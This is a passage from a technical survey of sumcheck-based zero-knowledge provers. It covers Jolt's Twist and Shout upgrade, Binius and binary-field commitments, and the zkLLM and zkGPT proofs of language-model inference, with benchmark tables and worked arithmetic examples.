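Critics also objected that the benchmarks left out precompiles, which are special-purpose proofs for common operations such as hashing. SP1's developer, Succinct, had reported speedups of up to 28 times over RISC Zero, and a16z crypto attributed everything beyond a factor of about 5 to better precompiles. In *Understanding Jolt*, Thaler argued that a zkVM with precompiles proves an enlarged instruction set rather than plain RISC-V, and that every hand-written circuit can introduce bugs. These are good reasons to leave precompiles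 out when comparing proof methods. But a customer proving a program full of hashes cares about the total time, and according to Thaler, every zkVM in use relied on precompiles.

Some replies concerned the standard of evidence. LambdaClass' *Why You Should Care About Benchmarks* objected to the claim that STARKs, the hash-based proofs of the StarkWare type, use over 100 GB of memory for small programs, because the claim came with no criterion for comparison and no figure for the alternatives. Succinct (2024) announced in August that SP1 had become about ten times faster since February, partly because of a new GPU prover, and accused RISC Zero of publishing a misleading comparison. Jolt's lead over SP1 predated most of this improvement.

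The company Stackr later compared five zkVMs on eight algorithms during a residency at Succinct. The code is in *succinct-residency-exps* (2024). Jolt ran out of memory and failed the test that verified a BLS signature, a type that Ethereum uses. The rankings should be treated with some caution because Succinct hosted the residency, but the failure is consistent with the memory use that a16z crypto had itself acknowledged.

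### Twist and Shout

Jolt's developers have since replaced both Lasso and the Spice memory check with methods from Setty and Thaler's *Twist and Shout* (January 2025). The paper introduces Shout for tables that never change and Twist for memory that a program can overwrite. Unlike Lasso, neither method needs products over long lists of triples.

Shout writes each address as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the chosen entry and 0 everywhere else. In the single-bit AND table, address 11 becomes (0,0,0,1) and address 01 becomes (0,1,0,0). The product of such a vector with the table (0,0,0,1) is the value at that address, here 1 and 0. If the vectors for all lookups form the rows of a matrix A, and T is the table, the list of results is v = A·T. This is a matrix product, and sumcheck can verify it in the same way as one in a neural network:

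v(r) = Σₖ A(r,k)·T(k).

The prover commits to A and shows that each row has exactly one 1, but it does not commit to v. Whenever another part of the proof uses the value of v at some point, a sumcheck reduces the claim about that value to claims about A and T. Polynomials handled this way are called virtual polynomials.

A one-hot vector of length 2¹²⁸ is too long to store, so the prover splits the address. For the 64-bit AND, it can use 16 pieces of eight bits, each with a one-hot vector of length 256. Each entry of the full vector is the product of 16 entries, one from each short vector. Together, the short vectors contain 16 ones and 4,080 zeros. As a16z crypto's *Introducing Twist and Shout* points out, zeros do not affect a curve-based commitment, so the prover can skip them. It commits to 16 ones instead of the 24 small numbers Lasso needed, and it keeps no counters.

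For memory that changes, Twist also commits to the increments, the difference each write makes to its cell. If a register starts at 0 and the program writes 5 and later 12, the increments are 5 and 7. The register's value at any time is the sum of its increments so far, so the full history of every cell can remain virtual. In the abstract (IACR, 2025), Setty and Thaler estimated that the two methods would make the prover at least 2 to 4 times faster than earlier methods in key applications, even if the earlier methods were allowed larger proofs.

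a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* reports what happened when the developers added both methods to Jolt. The prover reached more than 500,000 steps per second on a MacBook and over a million on a 32-core CPU, about six times as fast as a few months earlier. Proofs shrank to about 50 KB. The overhead, measured as processor cycles spent by the prover per cycle of the program, fell below 100,000. The post puts other projects at around a million, but gives no measurements for them. The code became simpler too. The verifier no longer has to know how each instruction splits into subtables, and just evaluates the instruction's multilinear extension at a random point. For AND that is a sum of 64 products.

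This speedup came without the switch that Thaler had announced in 2024 to the commitment scheme of Binius, which works in binary fields. Thaler had expected the switch soon and predicted a gain of at least five times. In March 2026 Jolt's benchmarks still used the 256-bit field of an elliptic curve.

### Fewer commitments, more sumcheck

In the 2025 survey, Thaler generalises from such systems that the fastest provers use sumcheck to exploit repeated structure in a computation, and he names the main techniques. Batch evaluation proves many evaluations of the same function together, as Shout does with a million ANDs. Read/write memory checking does something similar for a memory that changes. Virtual polynomials avoid commitments to values that follow from others. Sparse sumchecks let the prover skip zeros, and small-value preservation keeps numbers small for as long as possible.

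Jolt's profile supports the first half of the thesis, that sumcheck reduces commitments, but it also shows that work has shifted to the sumchecks themselves. Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) report in *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)* that the prover spends about 65 to 70 per cent of its time on sumchecks in runs of a billion steps. In the first release, the share was about half. Even if everything else took no time, the prover would be only about 1.5 times faster.

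Thaler had not expected sumchecks to take up most of Jolt's proving time. In 2023, a16z crypto's *Approaching the ‘lookup singularity’* stated that commitments would remain the bottleneck in Lasso and Jolt, and that if anything else dominates a SNARK prover's time, it is slower than it should be. By that standard Jolt's sumchecks were too slow, and there was in fact a lot of room to speed them up.

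The main waste was in the arithmetic. Most of Jolt's data consists of numbers of up to 64 bits, but the verifier's challenges are random elements of a 256-bit field. Once the prover uses the first challenge to merge table entries, all the entries become large. On an M4 Max laptop, Dao and colleagues measured 10.5 nanoseconds for multiplying two large numbers, 4.65 for a large and a small one, and 0.36 for two small ones. The table halves in each round, so the first three rounds account for seven eighths of the work.

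The prover can avoid much of this by doing the multiplications before it merges the entries. Suppose the sum runs over products of two tables, and the first challenge r will merge a with b in one table and c with d in the other. The new total is

Σ ((1−r)a + rb)·((1−r)c + rd) = (1−r)²·Σac + r(1−r)·Σ(ad+bc) + r²·Σbd.

The three sums on the right contain only small numbers, and the prover can compute them before it knows r. Dao and colleagues apply this to several rounds at a time and call it round batching. They also save work on the weights eq(r,x), which split into factors that the prover can store in short tables and reuse. A third technique, delayed reduction, adds up many products as ordinary integers and takes the remainder modulo the prime once at the end. A fourth, "univariate skip", is an idea from Angus Gruen that merges several early rounds into one with a polynomial of higher degree.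 Only this last change affects the verifier, which has slightly more to compute.

The 2025 version of *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving*, by Bagad, Dao and colleagues, reported that the first sumcheck of Spartan within Jolt became 2 to 3 times faster, and at least 20 times faster when the older method approached its memory limit. The 2026 version went further. The table shows the times for this sumcheck as Dao and colleagues added the techniques one by one, with univariate skip replacing round batching in the last row. The program being proved computed a chain of SHA-256 hashes.

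| Version | 7 million steps | 28 million steps | Peak memory at 28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook method | 5.9 s | 121.4 s | 50.1 GB |
| Split weights | 4.5 s | 40.3 s | 46.6 GB |
| Delayed reduction | 4.1 s | 39.6 s | 47.0 GB |
| Round batching | 0.68 s | 2.6 s | 15.0 GB |
| Univariate skip | 0.55 s | 2.1 s | 11.5 GB |

The speedup is 10.9-fold in the first column and 57.9-fold in the second, where the textbook method nearly exhausted the laptop's 64 GB of memory. The larger speedup therefore reflects memory limits more than savings in arithmetic. A streaming version reduced the additional memory at 28 million steps from 8.6 GB to 18 MB, but took 2.7 times as long as the fastest version.

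These gains apply to one part of the prover. The complete proof for the 7-million-step program took about 15.7 seconds, of which the optimized sumcheck took 3.4 per cent. With the textbook method, the proof would have taken about 21 seconds, so making this sumcheck eleven times faster shortened the time for the whole proof by only about a quarter. The techniques also made a sumcheck in Shout 1.7 to 2.2 times faster, which reduced its share of the proving time from 13 to 40 per cent, depending on the configuration, to between 8 and 23 per cent.

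With all the improvements, Jolt proved a run of 2²² steps in 9.8 seconds and one of 2²⁵ steps in 51 seconds on the M4 Max. That is about 430,000 and 650,000 steps per second, counting the padding that rounds each run up to a power of two. The second run needed 27.7 GB of memory. These figures are consistent with the speed that a16z crypto had announced for a MacBook, but they don't independently confirm it, because Thaler is one of the paper's authors.

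### From instructions to neural networks

Even at a million steps per second, a zkVM is a poor way to prove a large neural network. A language model with a billion parameters performs about a billion multiplications and a billion additions for each token (a word or word fragment) it produces. If each operation took one instruction and loading the weights from memory took none, proving a single token would still take more than half an hour. The matrix protocol from 2013 avoids this, and Thaler named it in the 2024 FAQ as a model for the precompiles that a sumcheck-based zkVM should use.

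Jolt Atlas, published in February 2026, removes the virtual processor. It reads a network in ONNX, an open file format that describes a model as a graph of operations on arrays of numbers, and applies Jolt's lookup method directly to those operations, so the prover has no instructions to fetch or registers to track. The lookups are most useful for the nonlinear functions between the matrix products, though not all of these can be split into smaller tables as neatly as AND. The exponential function can, because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b. For a function without such a rule, the table has to cover every possible input, so its size doubles with each extra bit of precision.

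## Binius and the move to small fields

Jolt's prover computes in a field of about 2²⁵⁶ elements because elliptic curves over much smaller fields are insecure. It therefore represents a one-bit flag as a 256-bit field element. Curve-based commitments avoid only part of this waste, since committing to a single bit takes as much work as committing to a 20-bit number.

Hash-based commitments don't need an elliptic curve, so their designers could choose smaller fields. According to *Binius* (2024), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, Plonky2 switched in 2022 to the 64-bit prime 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1, and other systems followed with 31-bit primes. But even in these fields, a bit takes as much work as any other element, because the prover extends each column with a Reed–Solomon code. The code treats the column's values as points on a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at further points, where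 the results can be as large as the field allows. Benjamin Diamond and Jim Posen of Ulvetanna, a company later renamed Irreducible, called this extra work embedding overhead and published Binius in 2023 to remove it.

### A field made of bits

The smallest field has two elements, 0 and 1. Addition is XOR, so 1 + 1 = 0, and multiplication is AND. Adding a new element x₀ with the rule x₀² = x₀ + 1 gives a larger field, much as adding i with i² = −1 to the real numbers gives the complex numbers. The larger field has four elements, 0, 1, x₀ and x₀ + 1, which fit into two bits. Adding another element x₁ with x₁² = x₁x₀ + 1 gives a field of 16 elements of four bits each. Each step doubles the number of bits, so seven steps lead from one bit to 128.

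In this tower, moving a value from a small field to a larger one only appends zeros to its bits. Multiplying a 128-bit element by a single bit is trivial because the result is either zero or the element itself.

Binius draws the verifier's challenges from the 128-bit field because, if they could only be 0 or 1, a cheating prover would have an even chance in every round of getting a challenge that failed to expose it. With the larger field, a cheating prover's chance of success in a sumcheck of degree 3 over 30 variables is below 2⁻¹²¹.

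Repeating the protocol with small challenges is a poor substitute for using large ones. Bagad, Domb and Thaler warn in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* that the Fiat-Shamir transform lets an attacker work on one round at a time. A 20-round protocol that needs k repetitions with a live verifier therefore needs about 20·k under Fiat-Shamir. Some projects had released code vulnerable to this attack.

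### Committing to bits in blocks

The first version of Binius adapted an existing commitment scheme, Brakedown. To commit to the table from the first sumcheck example, with rows (3,1) and (4,1) modulo 97, the prover treats each row as two points on a line and adds two more points, which gives (3,1,−1,−3) and (4,1,−2,−5). It then hashes the four columns into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose root serves as the commitment.

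To prove the value at (10,5), the prover weights the rows by 1 − 10 = −9 and 10, and sends the weighted sum, (13,1). The verifier extends this row to (13,1,−11,−23) and asks for some random columns. The third column holds −1 and −2, and −9·(−1) + 10·(−2) = −11, which matches the third entry of the extended row. A false row, once extended, would agree with the true one in at most one of the four columns. In practice the prover opens a few dozen columns. The verifier then weights the entries 13 and 1 by −4 and 5 and gets −47, or 50 modulo 97, which is the final value in the sumcheck example.

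Encoding single bits directly would fail, because a Reed–Solomon code needs a different field element for every position in the extended row. Diamond and Posen therefore pack neighboring bits into blocks, for instance 16 bits into one 16-bit element, and encode the blocks. The verifier's 128-bit weights still multiply each bit of a block separately. The code is linear, so the column check still works. The work of committing now depends on the total number of bits.

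Ulvetanna's *Binary Tower Efficiency* gives the time to commit to 2²⁸ values on one thread of an Intel i9-13900H laptop processor:

| Commitment scheme | 1-bit values | 8-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyrax, elliptic curve | 85.0 s | 118.6 s | 286.9 s | 605.5 s |
| Plonky2's scheme with Keccak, 64-bit prime | 29.4 s | 29.4 s | 29.4 s | 29.4 s |
| Binius | 0.59 s | 5.2 s | 29.4 s | 58.6 s |

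Binius was 50 times faster than Plonky2's scheme for bits, no faster for 32-bit values, and half as fast for 64-bit values.

Binius's proofs were originally large because the row that the prover sends grows with the square root of the data. Diamond and Posen, in *Polylogarithmic Proofs for Multilinears over Binary Towers*, replaced this part with FRI-Binius, which made the proofs about ten times smaller. The prover repeatedly halves the committed data by merging values in pairs with random challenges, as in sumcheck. The final number is the polynomial's value at those challenges. A parallel sumcheck turns the claim about the polynomial's value at the requested point into a claim about its value at the challenges. The idea comes from BaseFold, a scheme for prime fields by Hadas Zeilberger, Binyi Chen and Ben Fisch. Committing is as fast as before, but opening the same amount of data takes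 more work when the values are smaller.

### Proving hash functions

Ethereum uses the hash function Keccak throughout. Keccak keeps 1,600 bits in 25 words and scrambles them in 24 rounds, each made up of XORs, rotations and one step that needs AND. In a prime field, the XOR of two bits a and b is a + b − 2ab, which takes a multiplication, and the XOR of five bits, which Keccak uses in every round, is a polynomial of degree 5. In a binary field, the XOR of five bits is a + b + c + d + e. The AND step, which XORs a with (NOT b) AND c, becomes a + (1 + b)·c.

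Posen, in *a Hardware-Optimized SNARK*, compares the layouts. Plonky3, a successor to Plonky2 with a 31-bit field, uses 24 rows per Keccak permutation, each with 2,328 one-bit columns and 404 16-bit columns. That is 65,568 field elements, or about two million bits. Binius uses 1,536 rows with 60 columns of single bits, which makes 92,160 bits. Its checks build on HyperPlonk and its lookups on Lasso. Posen measured all the systems on a Google cloud server with 11 cores:

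| System | Permutations | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halo2, 256-bit field | 3,493 | 261 s | 39.5 KiB | 49 ms |
| Plonky3 with Keccak | 4,096 | 16.2 s | 1,790 KiB | 262 ms |
| Binius | 4,096 | 8.1 s | 4,737 KiB | 74 ms |

The 50-fold gain in committing to bits shrank to a twofold gain over Plonky3 because sumcheck now took longer than the commitments, as a16z crypto noted at the release. After the first challenge, the sumcheck prover works with 128-bit elements. The tower representation also slowed the prover. Posen's server performed 70 million multiplications per second in the 128-bit tower, but 613 million in a field of the same size with a different representation. The tower is better suited to custom chips. Posen estimated that, on programmable chips, the product of area and delay for a 32-bit tower multiplier would be about a fifth of that for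 a multiplier for the prime 2³¹ − 1.

Irreducible's *Binius64*, released in 2025, is designed for ordinary processors. It works with 64-bit words, so one constraint covers 64 ANDs, and a constraint can refer directly to a shifted word. According to Irreducible, this reduces constraint complexity 64-fold compared with working bit by bit.

The *Benchmarks Report* (2026), an independent comparison from an Ethereum Foundation project, tested Binius64 and 14 other systems on an Apple M1 with 16 GB of memory. Binius64 was the fastest for SHA-256, taking 103 milliseconds for a 2,048-byte message. Microsoft's Spartan2 and Polyhedra's Expander, which also use sumcheck, took 523 and 543 milliseconds. Binius64 used 160 MB of memory, compared with 1.9 GB for Spartan2 and 7 GB for Expander. It took 41 milliseconds for Keccak. The report names only two systems that combine zero knowledge, resistance to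 quantum computers and 128-bit security, and Binius64 is not one of them. The report counts Binius64 as quantum-resistant, so the tested version must have lacked zero knowledge, 128-bit security or both, although Irreducible describes Binius64 as zero-knowledge.

### Flock and BinarySpartan

*Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) gives up support for general programs to focus on proving large batches of the same circuit. It writes the circuit as an R1CS over bits. Each constraint is an AND of two XOR sums, so the prover doesn't need to commit to the results of XORs. Most of the remaining work is a heavily optimized zerocheck on the ANDs. *Flock* uses Diamond and Posen's ring-switching technique to link the packed commitment to claims about single bits.

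On one core of an Apple M4 Max, Flock proves 82,000 BLAKE3 compressions, 42,000 SHA-256 compressions or 30,000 Keccak permutations per second. (A compression is one call of the hash function's inner step.) For comparison, a16z crypto predicted in 2023 that an optimized Binius would prove over 5,000 Keccak permutations per second on one thread of an Intel server.

Bünz and colleagues put the overhead at less than 250 times the time needed to compute the hashes on the same core. Rothblum gives about 170 for SHA-256 and 245 for Keccak, and explains that the baseline program computed one hash at a time and did not use Apple's special instructions for SHA-256 and SHA-3. The overhead would be higher against a faster baseline. Rothblum also calls Flock a research prototype and advises against using it in production. Rothblum reports that Flock's lead over Binius64 on SHA-256 is 8.4-fold, while the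 paper's abstract reports more than ninefold.

Two months later, *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) reported similar or higher speeds from running the 2019 Spartan protocol over a binary field, with ring-switching and known sumcheck optimizations. It proved 872,000 BLAKE3 hashes per second on the 12 performance cores of an M4 Max, while Flock reached 660,000 on ten cores, so the difference per core is only about 10 per cent. An abstract posted a week before the last revision gave 547,000, which suggests that these rankings depend a lot on tuning.

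### Why neural networks need other fields

The bits 11 represent 3 as an integer, whose square is 9, but in the four-element field they represent x₀ + 1, whose square is x₀, or 10 in bits. Binary fields have no carries, so a prover that needs ordinary arithmetic has to build it from ANDs and XORs. Polyhedra's *New speed record in proving Keccak* attributes much of the overhead in proving SHA-256 and BLAKE to integer addition, which both hash functions mix with bit operations.

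Multiplication is worse, because multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 ANDs to pair up the bits and about 56 more for the carries. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 69 billion such multiplications, or about eight trillion ANDs. In a sample run on unnamed hardware, Binius64 proved a million 64-bit AND constraints in 0.13 seconds. At that rate, even with all 64 bits of every constraint in use, one matrix product would take more than four hours, not counting the additions. Binius64 also has a dedicated constraint for integer multiplication, but the matrix product would still need 69 billion of them.

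The sumcheck for matrix products avoids all of this in a prime field, but it relies on the field's addition and multiplication matching those of the integers. Over a binary field, the same protocol would correctly prove a different matrix product, which is useless for a neural network. Binary fields can still help with hashing, but most of a network's arithmetic is better done in a prime field.

### Primes of 31 bits

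The field's prime can be small. A sum of 4,096 products of signed 8-bit numbers stays below 68 million, far less than 2³¹. Larger values can overflow, so a prover for neural networks has to guard against this. The common choices are Mersenne-31 (2³¹ − 1), BabyBear and KoalaBear. *Sable* (2026), which describes a prover for large language models, attributes the move from 64-bit to 31-bit fields to the smaller fields' speed on CPUs and GPUs.

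Reducing a product modulo 2³¹ − 1 is easy because 2³¹ counts as 1, so the processor can add the high bits to the low bits. The same method works modulo 31, which is 2⁵ − 1. For example, 20·27 is 540, or 16·32 + 28. Adding 16 and 28 gives 44, or 1·32 + 12, and adding 1 and 12 gives 13, the remainder of 540 divided by 31. According to the *Benchmarks Report*, Mersenne-31, the field of integers modulo 2³¹ − 1, had more than 100 times the throughput of a 254-bit field used with elliptic curves on Apple's GPUs.

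The challenges can come from a larger field. For example, adding an element y with y³ = 5 to the 31-bit field gives a field with about 2⁹³ elements. Bagad and colleagues estimate that a multiplication in a fourfold extension of a 32-bit field takes 9 to 16 times as long as one in the base field. With the usual algorithm, about half of the sumcheck prover's multiplications are of this slower kind, so the prover is at least 5 to 8 times slower than it would be if it worked only in the base field. Small fields therefore save less in sumcheck than in commitments. They are also a bad choice for statements that already involve a large prime, such as the validity of an elliptic-curve signature.

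### Rival zkVMs

Succinct's SP1, which competed with Jolt in the 2024 benchmarks, was a STARK built on polynomials in a single variable. In May 2025 Succinct announced *SP1 Hypercube*, a version that uses sumcheck and multilinear polynomials instead. According to Succinct's documentation, it uses zerocheck for the constraints, LogUp-GKR for the lookups that connect the tables, and a BaseFold commitment. A method called the jagged commitment packs columns of different lengths together, so the prover doesn't have to pad them all to the same length.

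Succinct reported that Hypercube was up to five times as fast as the previous SP1 on computation-heavy programs and up to twice as fast on work dominated by precompiles, such as proving Ethereum blocks. In November 2025, according to *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs*, it proved 99.7 per cent of Ethereum blocks in under 12 seconds, the interval between blocks, on 16 Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards. Six months earlier it had used 200 GPUs, according to *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*. These are the company's own measurements, and the gains came from better hardware use and tuning as well as the new protocol. L2BEAT, a site that tracks the risks of blockchain systems, reports 98 bits of proven security, calculated with a tool from the Ethereum Foundation.

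StarkWare, which had argued with a16z crypto in 2023 over the speed of commitments, moved to a 31-bit field with its prover Stwo. The documentation for StarkWare's blockchain, Starknet (2025), still lists Stwo as a STARK, along with RISC Zero and OpenVM, so Stwo is evidence of the move to small fields but not of the return of sumcheck.

The same documentation includes CPU benchmarks from July 2025, run on an AMD server with 48 virtual cores. In Starknet's figures for a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, Jolt was about four times as fast as Stwo at 32,768 iterations, but only 1.4 times as fast at 131,072. Jolt was also much faster than SP1, RISC Zero and OpenVM, but the times for those three included compressing many proofs into one.

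## zkLLM and zkGPT: the first sumcheck proofs of language models

Sumcheck can verify a language model's matrix products with little extra work, so most of the work is in proving the functions between them. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) and *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) were the first sumcheck-based provers for language models. Newer provers have since superseded both. By November 2026, *Sable* could prove 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and Anthropic's FlashProve could handle a model with 400 billion parameters.

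### The functions between the matrix products

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer represents a text as a matrix with one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and passes this matrix through a stack of similar blocks. Each block starts with attention, which lets tokens draw on one another. It multiplies the matrix by three weight matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes

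softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d)·V,

where d is the length of a query. The product Q·Kᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing by the row's total. The block also normalizes each row using its mean and standard deviation, and applies further weight matrices with an activation function such as GELU between them.

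Softmax is the hardest of these functions to prove because each output depends on a whole row of scores. Even with 32 tokens and 16-bit scores, a row has 2⁵¹² possible values, too many to list in a lookup table.

Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, usually apply softmax only once, after the last layer, and earlier provers left it out. Tianyi Liu, Xiang Xie and Yupeng Zhang had already applied sumcheck to such networks in zkCNN, published in 2021. They designed a special sumcheck for convolutions and changed GKR so that a gate can read weights directly from the input layer, whereas ordinary GKR has to pass them through every layer in between. According to Sun and colleagues, zkCNN took less than two minutes for networks the size of VGG, an image classifier. For operations such as comparisons, however, the prover had to split numbers into bits, which adds many values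 to the proof.

### tlookup

zkLLM replaces the bits with table lookups. It first multiplies all weights and inputs by 2¹⁶ and rounds them to integers. A product of two such numbers contains the factor 2¹⁶ twice, so the prover must divide by 2¹⁶ and round again.

With a factor of 10 instead, 2.3 × 1.9 becomes 23 × 19 = 437. Dividing by 10 and rounding gives 44, which stands for 4.4. The prover shows that 437 = 10·44 − 3 and that the remainder −3 is in the table of permitted remainders, −5 to 4. The wrong result 43 would leave a remainder of 7, which is not in the table.

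Lookups can also prove that a function was applied correctly, if the table lists its inputs and outputs. ReLU, for example, is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The verifier picks a random number α, and both parties merge each input x and output y into x + α·y. For inputs from −2 to 2 and α = 10, the merged table is −2, −1, 0, 11, 22. A false claim that ReLU(−1) is 2 gives 19, which isn't in the table. Rounding and ReLU have separate tables of 2¹⁶ entries each because a joint table would need about 2³².

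The lookup argument, tlookup, is a version of LogUp for tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A single sumcheck verifies both the reciprocals and the sums of fractions. Each reciprocal depends on only one entry, so a GPU can compute thousands at once. Sun and colleagues contrast this with older lookup arguments based on single-variable polynomials, which must do much of their work in sequence.

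The drawback, as in basic LogUp, is that the prover has to commit to the reciprocals. By Thaler's rule of thumb, committing to each one takes about 13 times as much work as committing to a 16-bit value. LogUp-GKR was already available by then and would have avoided these commitments.

### zkAttn: splitting the exponential

zkAttn, Sun and colleagues' protocol for attention, avoids both the division in softmax and the enormous table. Subtracting the same number from every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, so zkAttn subtracts the logarithm of the sum of the row's exponentials. The exponentials of the shifted scores then sum to 1, so no division is needed.

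For example, for the scores 1 and 2 the total is e¹ + e² = 10.11, and its logarithm is about 2.31. The shifted scores are −1.31 and −0.31, and their exponentials, 0.270 and 0.733, are the softmax weights up to rounding. The prover only has to show that the weights in each row add up to roughly 1, not that it computed the logarithm correctly. If it had used a shift of 2.5, the weights would have been 0.223 and 0.607, which add up to only 0.83.

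To prove an exponential, the prover splits the exponent into digits:

e^(−1.31) = e^(−1) · e^(−0.3) · e^(−0.01) = 0.3679 · 0.7408 · 0.9900 = 0.2698.

Each factor comes from a table with ten entries, whereas a single table would need a thousand. The prover shows that the digits add up to the exponent, looks up each factor, and proves the product with a sumcheck.

If any of the highest digits is not zero, the exponential is so close to zero that the table can return 0. The lowest digits barely change the result, so the prover can treat their factors as 1. In the example, dropping the last digit would give 0.2725, which is 1 per cent too high.

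In its tests, zkLLM multiplied the scores by 2⁶⁴, and the results fit easily in the large field. The prover split each scaled score into five 16-bit digits. It treated the factors of the three lowest digits as 1, and the other two digits covered scores up to 2¹⁶ in steps of 2⁻¹⁶. Five tables of 65,536 entries replaced one of 2⁸⁰ entries, and the prover handled five digits per score instead of 80 bits. Because the prover rounds each factor, using fewer digits would reduce the rounding error but make the tables larger.

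The same methods handle most other functions. The sigmoid of z is the first softmax weight of the pair (z, 0), and GELU is approximately z times the sigmoid of 1.702·z. For normalization, the prover scales the number down with one lookup and finds the reciprocal of its square root with another.

Sun and colleagues put the total error in the attention weights at about 0.01 per row, which they consider comparable to the rounding error of the 16-bit floating-point numbers that language models normally use. On web text from the C4 dataset, the perplexity of LLaMa-2-13B (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose only from 6.520 to 6.528. But the tolerance also lets the prover choose among several slightly different shifts that pass the check and lead to slightly different outputs. When two candidates for the next token have almost the same score, this choice could change which one is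 selected.

### Thirteen billion parameters on one GPU

Sun and colleagues tested zkLLM on an Nvidia A100 with 40 GB of memory and inputs of 2,048 tokens. The table shows four of the eight models they tried. The prover commits to a model once and can reuse the commitment for any number of proofs.

| Model | Committing | Proving | Proof size | Verification | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 11.8 s | 73.9 s | 141 kB | 0.34 s | 1.9 GB |
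| OPT-1.3B | 127 s | 221 s | 147 kB | 0.90 s | 3.7 GB |
| LLaMa-2-7B | 531 s | 620 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s | 15.5 GB |
| LLaMa-2-13B | 986 s | 803 s | 188 kB | 3.95 s | 23.1 GB |

The commitment to LLaMa-2-13B takes up 11 MB. It uses Hyrax, an elliptic-curve scheme without a trusted setup.

Proving time grew much more slowly than model size. OPT-13B has about a hundred times as many parameters as OPT-125M but took 713 seconds, less than ten times as long. Sun and colleagues attribute this to better use of the GPU and to intermediate computations that differ less between the models than their parameter counts do. The time for attention depended mainly on the length of the input. At 2,048 tokens, each attention head has about 4.2 million scores, whatever the size of the model.

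They also report a roughly 50-fold speedup over an earlier system by Daniel Kang and others. That system ran out of memory for models larger than GPT-2, so the comparison relies partly on extrapolated times. The gain in scale is clearer, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls zkLLM a milestone for extending such proofs beyond convolutional networks.

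### zkGPT: checking results instead of computing them

Qu and colleagues wanted to let customers check that a provider had not secretly swapped in a smaller model, and to produce the proofs on an ordinary server without a GPU. They built on zkCNN's code, using GKR for additions and multiplications and Lasso for lookups.

For the linear layers, they sped up the main step of Thaler's 2013 protocol, which collapses each matrix into a single row or column. Suppose four entries a, b, c and d have to be combined at the random point (x,y). The result is

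(1−x)·[(1−y)·a + y·b] + x·[(1−y)·c + y·d].

The entries are 16-bit integers, so the prover can use repeated addition to list every multiple of 1−y and y that it might need. It then looks up each product inside the brackets instead of multiplying. It also skips the zeros that pad the matrix to a power of two. For a 3,072 × 768 matrix in GPT-2, this replaces 8.4 million multiplications and 4.2 million additions with about 4.5 million additions. Qu and colleagues measured a drop from 9.8 to 1.5 seconds on one thread for all the weight matrices in GPT-2.

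For the nonlinear layers, the prover supplies the result of a division or square root, and the proof only checks that it is correctly rounded. For example, 17/5 rounds to 3, because 3 satisfies

5·(2·3 − 1) ≤ 2·17 < 5·(2·3 + 1),

or 25 ≤ 34 < 35. The false answer 4 would require 35 ≤ 34. Similarly, 4 is the rounded square root of 20 because 7² ≤ 4·20 < 9². Each operation therefore takes one range check, where some earlier systems needed hundreds or thousands of constraints. The ranges can exceed 2³², but Lasso can split such a table into small ones. Exponentials use an ordinary table of inputs and outputs.

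A new approximation replaces GELU. It equals ReLU for large inputs and ReLU minus a cubic polynomial near zero, with a largest error of 0.012 between −4 and 4. The proof is therefore about a slightly altered GPT-2, but its perplexity rose by less than 0.5 on three text datasets, for instance from 29.3 to 29.5 on WikiText-2.

**Constraint fusion.** Range checks were the main bottleneck, so Qu and colleagues looked for rounding steps they could merge. Take the standard deviation of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2. A system that rounds after each step gets a mean of 1, a variance of 0 (rounded from 0.4) and a standard deviation of 0, and it needs three range checks. With fusion, the prover rounds only at the end, from √0.4 ≈ 0.63 to 1, and needs one range check. The squared deviations add up to 2, so the check is 5·1² ≤ 4·2 < 5·3². The fused result is also more accurate, and Qu and colleagues show that merging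 two rounding steps never increases the final rounding error.

Fusion does not work across an exponential because the table needs an integer input. Elsewhere, it cut rounding steps by nearly 30 per cent in attention and by about half in normalization and GELU.

zkGPT also uses a technique called circuit squeeze to make better use of parallel processors. GKR works layer by layer, so small layers leave most processor cores idle. Because zkGPT's prover has already committed to the rounded intermediate results, the checks on different parts of the model do not depend on one another and can be placed side by side in a few wide layers. Committing to these results gives up part of GKR's usual saving on commitments, but it took only 0.8 seconds.

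The complete proof for GPT-2 took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core Intel server. Without fusion it would have taken 33.2 seconds, and without circuit squeeze 36.5. Lookups still accounted for 12.1 of the 21.8 seconds.

### The claimed speedups

Qu and colleagues report that zkGPT is 279 times as fast as a system by Meng Hao and others and 185 times as fast as ZKML, which is based on Plonk. They also compared it with zkLLM and a system by Tao Lu and others:

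| System | Hardware | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and others | sum of published figures | 6,096 s | not given | 6.85 GB |
| ZKML | CPU, 32 threads | 4,026 s | 12.1 s | 7.8 kB |
| Lu and others | CPU, 32 threads | 112.3 s | 31.4 s | 2.24 GB |
| zkLLM | A100 GPU | 15.8 s | 0.54 s | 126 kB |
| zkGPT | CPU, 32 threads | 21.8 s | 0.35 s | 101 kB |

The factor of 279 is less reliable than the factor of 185. Hao and others had not released their code and did not support proofs of a whole model, so Qu and colleagues added up the times published for separate parts. They ran ZKML themselves. zkGPT is faster than ZKML, but its proof is more than ten times as long.

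zkLLM was faster than zkGPT in this test. Qu and colleagues attribute this to hardware, because the A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, 30 times that of their processor. But that figure is for the GPU's half-precision matrix units, which are of little use for arithmetic modulo a 254-bit prime. The real difference in hardware is therefore smaller than 30-fold.

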